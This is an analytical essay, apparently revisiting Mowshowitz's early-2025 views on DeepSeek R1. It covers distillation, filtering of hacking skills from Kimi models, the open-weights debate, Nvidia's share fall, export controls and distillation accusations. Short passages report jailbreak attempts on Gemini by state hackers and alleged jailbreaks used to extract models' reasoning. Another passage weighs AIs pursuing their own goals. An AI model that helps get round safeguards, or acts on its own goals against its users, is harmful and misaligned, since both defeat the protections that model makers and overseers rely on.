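The price and the number of examples are right, but the rest is wrong. *Sky-T1*, the announcement from Berkeley's NovaSky group, is dated 9 January 2025 in its citation line, eleven days before DeepSeek released R1. NovaSky fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model without reasoning training, on answers from QwQ, an open reasoning model also from Alibaba. The answers were to mathematics, coding and science problems. Before training, NovaSky discarded the wrong answers and had GPT-4o-mini reformat the rest.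 It used no reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen before training | Sky-T1 | QwQ (the teacher) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 9.8% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 45.5% | 56.8% | 52.5% | 75.2% |

NovaSky described Sky-T1 as on par with o1-preview. That is fair for mathematics and code, though its lead on the AIME is only one problem out of 30. In science Sky-T1 was far behind. The $450 paid for 19 hours on eight chips, but not for QwQ's answers or earlier attempts. In one of those attempts, the AIME score fell to 36.7% when the group added coding examples. NovaSky also tried models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and saw only modest gains.

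Sky-T1 supports the broader point that reasoning is cheap to add, but it also shows that people could already do this before R1, using an open model as the teacher. It therefore cannot show what R1's release made possible. The release gave people a better teacher. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, but DeepSeek trained it on almost 50 times as many examples as were used for Sky-T1, so the teacher explains only part of the difference.

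### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safety training teaches a model not to output dangerous information, but fine-tuning can undo this. A developer could instead remove that information from the base model's training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

If so, filtering counters the premise that anyone can cheaply strip out the protection, because the model has no hidden knowledge to uncover. The other premises still hold, though filtering makes the missing ability harder to add. A user who has the missing documents can train the model on them or paste them into a prompt. But the user first has to find those documents and know which ones matter, which many of the people Mowshowitz worried about could not do.

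Moonshot, another Chinese company, tried a form of filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from training because it planned to release the weights. In Moonshot's tests of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

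The cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the hacking ability probably came with general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering should work better on knowledge that has few other uses, such as the details of making a particular pathogen.

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and changed mainly the later training, as Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The cuts came after the base model existed, so K3.1 Pro doesn't test filtering from the start either. K3's weights are public too, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. The argument that "v3 implies r1" therefore applies to hacking as it did to reasoning, because another company with enough computing power could start from K3 and put back the training that Moonshot left out.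 Moonshot's 90.5% version is evidence that this would work.

Still, Moonshot did make small cuts, which show that a company committed to open weights can treat a dangerous ability as a reason to hold something back. In January 2025 Mowshowitz had mocked the idea that companies would know better than to release the weights of a truly dangerous model, and had pointed out that releasing such a model was DeepSeek's stated mission.

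### The case for open weights

Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability, according to a statement that InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) quotes in Ukrainian. Defenders of open models rely on a similar test, which compares a release with what people can already get. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored 85.7% on the same hacking tasks. The released K3.1 Pro scored lower and the unfiltered version scored higher, so K3.1 Pro would have failed the test without the filtering.

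R1 does fairly well on this test. V3 and QwQ were already open, and QwQ could already be used to teach other models to reason. Mowshowitz partly applied the test himself when he counted o3-mini as another route to the same abilities. But his first premise implies a weakness in the test. Each release permanently raises the level against which people judge the next one, so a long series of small steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved in one step. K3 scored 33.3% in the summer of 2026, and by October a model that scored 81% could pass the test.

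Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, defended open models on different grounds. In Mowshowitz's unsympathetic summary in *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday*, Thompson argued that nobody can stop the creation of AI more capable than people, so the safest course is to have many such AIs in many hands, so that no small group can use them to rule everyone else. Mowshowitz was astounded that intelligent people believed this. He thought the argument addressed the possibility that the wrong humans would gain power but overlooked the possibility that all humans would lose it.

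The disagreement depends on whether AIs remain tools. If they reliably do what their users want, Thompson has the better argument, because it would be dangerous for a handful of companies to have sole control of them, and keeping weights closed would make that worse. R1 was such a tool, and its release weakened a few American companies' control of reasoning models. Thompson's argument fails if AIs pursue their own goals, or if competition forces people to hand them decisions. In either case, having many copies doesn't help and may make it harder for people to act together.

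Open weights also have everyday benefits. NovaSky published Sky-T1's code, data and weights because the secrecy around models like o1 kept academics out of the research. Kevin Xu could check whether the political censorship in DeepSeek's chatbot was also in the underlying model only because he could run an open DeepSeek model on his own machine. People who run a model themselves don't have to send private questions to DeepSeek or anyone else. Murphy and colleagues count privacy among the benefits worth preserving, although their own results worried them. Mowshowitz accepted that an open R1 would be useful, and he called for research into ways to make AI safe while keeping it as open as possible.

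Moonshot also argues that open weights let more organizations check their own software for flaws. Mowshowitz had little faith in this defence, which works best when defenders have stronger models than attackers. According to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open models of mid-2026 had the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

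AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test, it failed all 41 tasks that involved taking control by exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best models completed about 20. Their lead is a matter of months and has been shrinking. It protects people only if defenders use those months to find and fix the flaws that the next open models will be able to exploit.

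### Evidence of misuse

The evidence that open models can do harm is much stronger than the evidence that people have used R1 or its successors to do it. For example, K3 attempted attacks despite its safeguards, but it did so at the request of government testers at AISI and CAISI.

The first comprehensive evidence of state-backed hackers using AI involved a closed model, Google's Gemini. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Google reported in early 2025 that groups from more than 20 countries had used it. They used Gemini mostly as a research assistant, and their attempts to bypass its safety controls with publicly available jailbreaks failed. Google could see this activity because it took place on its own service, and it closed the hackers' accounts. DeepSeek cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of R1.

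Known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, whichever kind criminals prefer. A model's contribution to a harm is also hard to judge. Murphy and colleagues called the evidence on harm mixed because AI models had contributed to terrorism, influence campaigns and suicides, but people had other ways of doing all of these. Neither their study nor Google's report traces a real-world harm to R1. This is only weak evidence that the release was safe, since misuse on a private machine leaves no record with the model's developer.

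## How investors and governments reacted

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and the stock market did not react to either. Then people who did not follow AI discovered the company's free app, which had been out since 11 January. Downloads reached about 300,000 a day, and by the end of the weekend of 25 January the app was first in the American iPhone app store. On Monday 27 January the shares of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 16.9%. Nvidia lost more than $500 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any stock in history. On Tuesday the shares rose 8.8%, which recovered about 43% of the loss, though Mowshowitz wrote in *DeepSeek Lemon It's Wednesday* that it recovered half.

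Mowshowitz found the timing of investors' reaction absurd. R1 had been public for a week and V3 for a month, so in his view the only real news that Monday was that DeepSeek's app had become popular.

### What the $5.5 million covered

Many people believed that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for $5.5 million. That figure is the market price of the computing power for V3's training run, which took about 2.75 million chip-hours at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

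DeepSeek, however, trained V3 on its own cluster of Nvidia H800s rather than on rented chips. It had carefully tuned the cluster to work with its software, and building it cost far more than $5.5 million. The figure also excludes salaries, data, the research behind the method, and the comparatively small cost of turning V3 into R1. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought running DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million a year, and possibly more than $1 billion.

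Mowshowitz believed the $5.5 million figure but thought people were misusing it by comparing one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (2025), he likened this to comparing one company's spending on apples with another's spending on food. A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei also estimated that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that cost $30 million would cost $7.5 million a year later, so V3's $5.5 million was low but not far from the trend.

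### Why Mowshowitz bought Nvidia shares

Mowshowitz thought the news should have raised Nvidia's share price, and he bought more shares on the day it fell. He relied on the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Likewise, if AI becomes cheaper, people will use it more. Reasoning models also need chips every time they answer a question. Since DeepSeek had published its methods, companies with far more chips could use them to build better models than DeepSeek could.

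Greater efficiency increases demand for chips only if customers want enough extra work done. If each chip does ten times as much work, they must want more than ten times as much for chip sales to grow. Mowshowitz accepted that someone who expected AI to stop improving soon and to have a fixed set of uses could reasonably predict lower sales. He also thought Nvidia could sell every chip it made whatever happened, which weakens the case for either a rise or a fall.

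Mowshowitz blamed the fall in Nvidia's share price mainly on investors' mood, made worse by those who had borrowed to buy shares and had to sell when the price dropped. He did think OpenAI and Meta had reason to worry, because OpenAI had a strong new competitor and Meta had lost its lead in open models.

The financial columnist Matt Levine suggested that a long article by Jeffrey Emanuel might have caused the fall. In it, Emanuel argued that Nvidia's moats, the advantages that protect it from competitors, were weaker than investors believed. Mowshowitz thought this argument was good but rejected Emanuel's further claim that the industry had bought far too many chips. The Jevons paradox does not refute the argument about moats, because demand for chips could grow while customers bought them from Nvidia's competitors.

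Another theory was that traders had sold Nvidia shares because they knew in advance about a tariff threat. Late on Monday, after the fall, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. Mowshowitz doubted the theory, because investors already knew something of the threat, it was probably a bluff, and it was too small to explain a 17% fall. Nvidia's price did not move when the threat became public, which may have been because nobody believed Trump or because those who did had sold earlier in the day. By May, Mowshowitz was less sure, and accepted that insider trading on Trump's announcements might explain much of the fall.

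Mowshowitz correctly predicted that American companies would keep increasing their spending on computing power. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (2026). By October 2026, their plans for the year totaled as much as $740 billion, based on the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

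Anyone who sold Nvidia because they thought DeepSeek had made large data centers unnecessary was therefore wrong. But cheaper AI didn't necessarily cause the increase in spending, since the companies already planned to spend heavily. Morgan Stanley reported that week that its industry contacts saw no effect on plans to buy chips.

A higher Nvidia share price later would not prove Mowshowitz right either, because it would reflect everything that had happened since, including new models, export rules and changes in interest rates. To show that the fall was a mistake, he would need to know what the shares would have been worth without DeepSeek. Nvidia's 4% rise after DeepSeek's next release, in May 2025, is a poor test of how investors should have reacted to R1, because that release was a minor update that hardly anyone discussed. Mowshowitz noted the rise, and the writer Gwern took it as a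 refutation of the idea that R1 had caused the crash.

### How far behind DeepSeek remained

In January 2025 Mowshowitz told people who thought China had taken the lead to calm down. He wrote that America was still dominant, though its lead was smaller than people had thought. He expected DeepSeek to release V4 and R2 during 2025, both far better than V3 and R1, and American companies to improve their own models just as much.

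Neither V4 nor R2 came out in 2025. In May DeepSeek released R1-0528, an improved R1 that it called a minor trial upgrade. V3.2 followed in December, and the first V4 models on 24 April 2026, as Willison recorded. DeepSeek seems never to have released an R2, which it needed less once V4 could reason at several levels of effort. Mowshowitz had relayed Amodei's prediction that general and reasoning models would merge in this way.

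ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, a newsletter article that draws on Chinese press reports, attributes V4's delay to a failed training run in mid-2025, the move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and disagreements inside DeepSeek. The company also lost important researchers to competitors. V4 still needed Nvidia chips for training, and DeepSeek warned at the model's release that a shortage of advanced chips limited how many customers it could serve. This supports Mowshowitz's view that chips were DeepSeek's main constraint, but it also shows that he gave too little weight to other problems, including pressure to prove that Chinese chips were good enough.

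CAISI (2026), the American government's testing center, estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and it checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

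| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (visual puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |

The questions in the first three tests are public, and V4 came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on each. The last two tests use private questions, and V4 trailed by more than 30 points on both. One possible reason is that DeepSeek had trained V4 for the kinds of tests that companies usually report. CAISI combined all its results into a single rating, where a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

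Mowshowitz was right that the United States would stay ahead of China. When R1 came out, it was roughly level with OpenAI's o1-preview, which was four months old. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quoted, put R1-0528 between four and eleven months behind, depending on the test. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire put the American lead at about seven months. These estimates use different tests, so they can't show whether the gap widened.

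His colleague Michael Horowitz argued in the same article that the lead matters less than which country's AI people use. V4 was open and cost at most a quarter as much as its American competitors, and Chinese models had more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Mowshowitz's forecast was about ability, so it could be right even if more people used Chinese AI than American AI.

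### Race rhetoric and bans on the app

Mowshowitz feared two opposite policy mistakes. To beat China, America might rush to build AI more capable than people, with no plan for controlling it. Or it might give up its advantage by ending export controls on chips, and perhaps by releasing its best models openly.

American officials and AI executives soon spoke of a race. Trump called R1 a wake-up call, and his adviser David Sacks cited it as proof that Trump had been right to repeal President Biden's order on AI. Trump signed the repeal on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model cannot have prompted it. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the company would bring forward some releases. Mowshowitz took this to mean moving faster with fewer precautions, although Altman had not mentioned precautions. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for democracies to gain a lasting lead by using AI to improve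 AI. This dismayed Mowshowitz, who thought of Anthropic as having been founded to make AI safe.

In June 2025 the administration removed the word "safety" from the name of its testing institute, which became CAISI. Its AI plan the following month, *Winning the Race*, encouraged American companies to release open models. Safety lost standing in Washington, as Mowshowitz had feared, but CAISI continued to test models for dangerous abilities, including the hacking skills of Kimi K3.

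Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices on 31 January 2025, and Australia banned it from federal government devices four days later. The bans responded to a real risk, because the app collected details such as users' IP addresses and typing patterns and stored them in China. Mowshowitz used the website instead of the app. A ban on the app does not affect downloaded copies of R1.

### Whether Trump let China buy American chips

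On 28 January 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that he was not very worried about the export controls. He was certain that Trump would not react to an impressive Chinese model by letting China buy American chips. A day later he sounded less confident, and listed removing the controls among the mistakes America was dangerously close to making.

The Trump administration at first seemed likely to tighten American limits on chip exports to China. By the end of January 2025 it was considering restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with those limits. In April it began to require licenses for H20 sales to China, which stopped the sales, but in July it agreed to grant the licenses.

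After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump went further and said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, and in January 2026 the government eased its licensing rules, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

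Approvals did not lead quickly to deliveries. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US government approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the records list them as not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had arrived, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. It gave no reason, although the United States had issued new export rules that week.

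Mowshowitz's prediction about Trump was therefore wrong, even if DeepSeek was not Trump's reason. Reuters linked the decision to the summit and to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head at the time. Huang had long argued that America gained nothing by leaving the Chinese market to others, since China could make AI models and chips anyway. DeepSeek's strong models made his argument more believable.

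Mowshowitz and Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from R1, that the controls were working. They took as evidence a statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the company's main limit was a lack of chips. V4's delay and limited service support this view. However, American officials said DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. If so, the controls were slowing DeepSeek down but not cutting it off from advanced chips.

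### The distillation complaint

In late January 2025, OpenAI and Sacks accused DeepSeek of training R1 by distilling OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz found the complaint funny because OpenAI was itself accused of using other people's work without permission. He thought DeepSeek had probably broken OpenAI's terms of service but had almost certainly not committed theft in the sense its accusers meant. He considered V3 the more impressive achievement and said it was "definitely not distillation at all", because DeepSeek had explained how it trained both models. However, DeepSeek had disclosed much less about its training data than about its methods, and whether it used distillation depends on where that data came from.

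By May, Mowshowitz had partly changed his mind and called DeepSeek's denial questionable. Users had noticed that R1-0528 wrote less like OpenAI's GPT-4o and more like Google's Gemini, which suggested that DeepSeek had switched the model it was copying. Mowshowitz added that a company that depends on distillation is further behind than its models make it seem, because it needs others to make the advances first.

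In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of together generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation.

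SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies said DeepSeek had run an organized distillation campaign since late 2024 that helped train R1 and V3. They called the $5.6 million figure for V3 "misleading" because it left out the true cost of the data. DeepSeek had also allegedly used jailbreaks to make models write out their reasoning step by step, which the models' makers try to prevent.

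Most of the models on the agencies' list are too recent to have helped with the original R1 or V3. DeepSeek had released both by 20 January 2025, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 or Grok 4 existed. Only the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough. The agencies may have been counting later versions, such as R1-0528. The list is therefore much stronger evidence about DeepSeek's later work than about the models Mowshowitz was defending in January.

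China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusations, saying they had no factual or legal basis and calling distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out, does not mean that the government directed them.

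Mowshowitz had also said that American companies could do nothing about distillation. The agencies disagreed and advised companies to look for suspicious groups of accounts, share what they found, and quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. This could slow distillation, but honest customers mistaken for distillers might also get worse answers without knowing it.

Mowshowitz underestimated how much distillation matters to export controls, which he supported. The controls work by making it expensive for Chinese companies to develop new abilities, but distillation lets them copy some of those abilities with far fewer chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. Companies still need chips to run a model for millions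 of customers, however, and DeepSeek was short of those too.

### Beijing and open weights

Mowshowitz expected trouble between DeepSeek and the Chinese government because DeepSeek wanted to build AGI and give it to everyone, while the Communist Party wanted to stay in control. He thought R1 had surprised the government, which would celebrate DeepSeek's success but object to open releases as the models became more capable. He also doubted DeepSeek's commitment to open releases. Liang had said the company would not close its models because building a strong technical ecosystem had to come first, and Mowshowitz wondered what the company would prioritize after that.

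DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, and was still publishing the weights of updated versions in July and August 2026, as Willison noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026). Some other Chinese companies had begun to keep their models closed, but ChinaTalk attributed this to a shortage of money and expected Beijing to do little to encourage or prevent it.

The Chinese government instead reportedly influenced the choice of hardware and had DeepSeek adapt V4 to run on Huawei's chips. Mowshowitz's prediction was about much more capable models than V4, so the government may still restrict open releases that it sees as a threat to its control.
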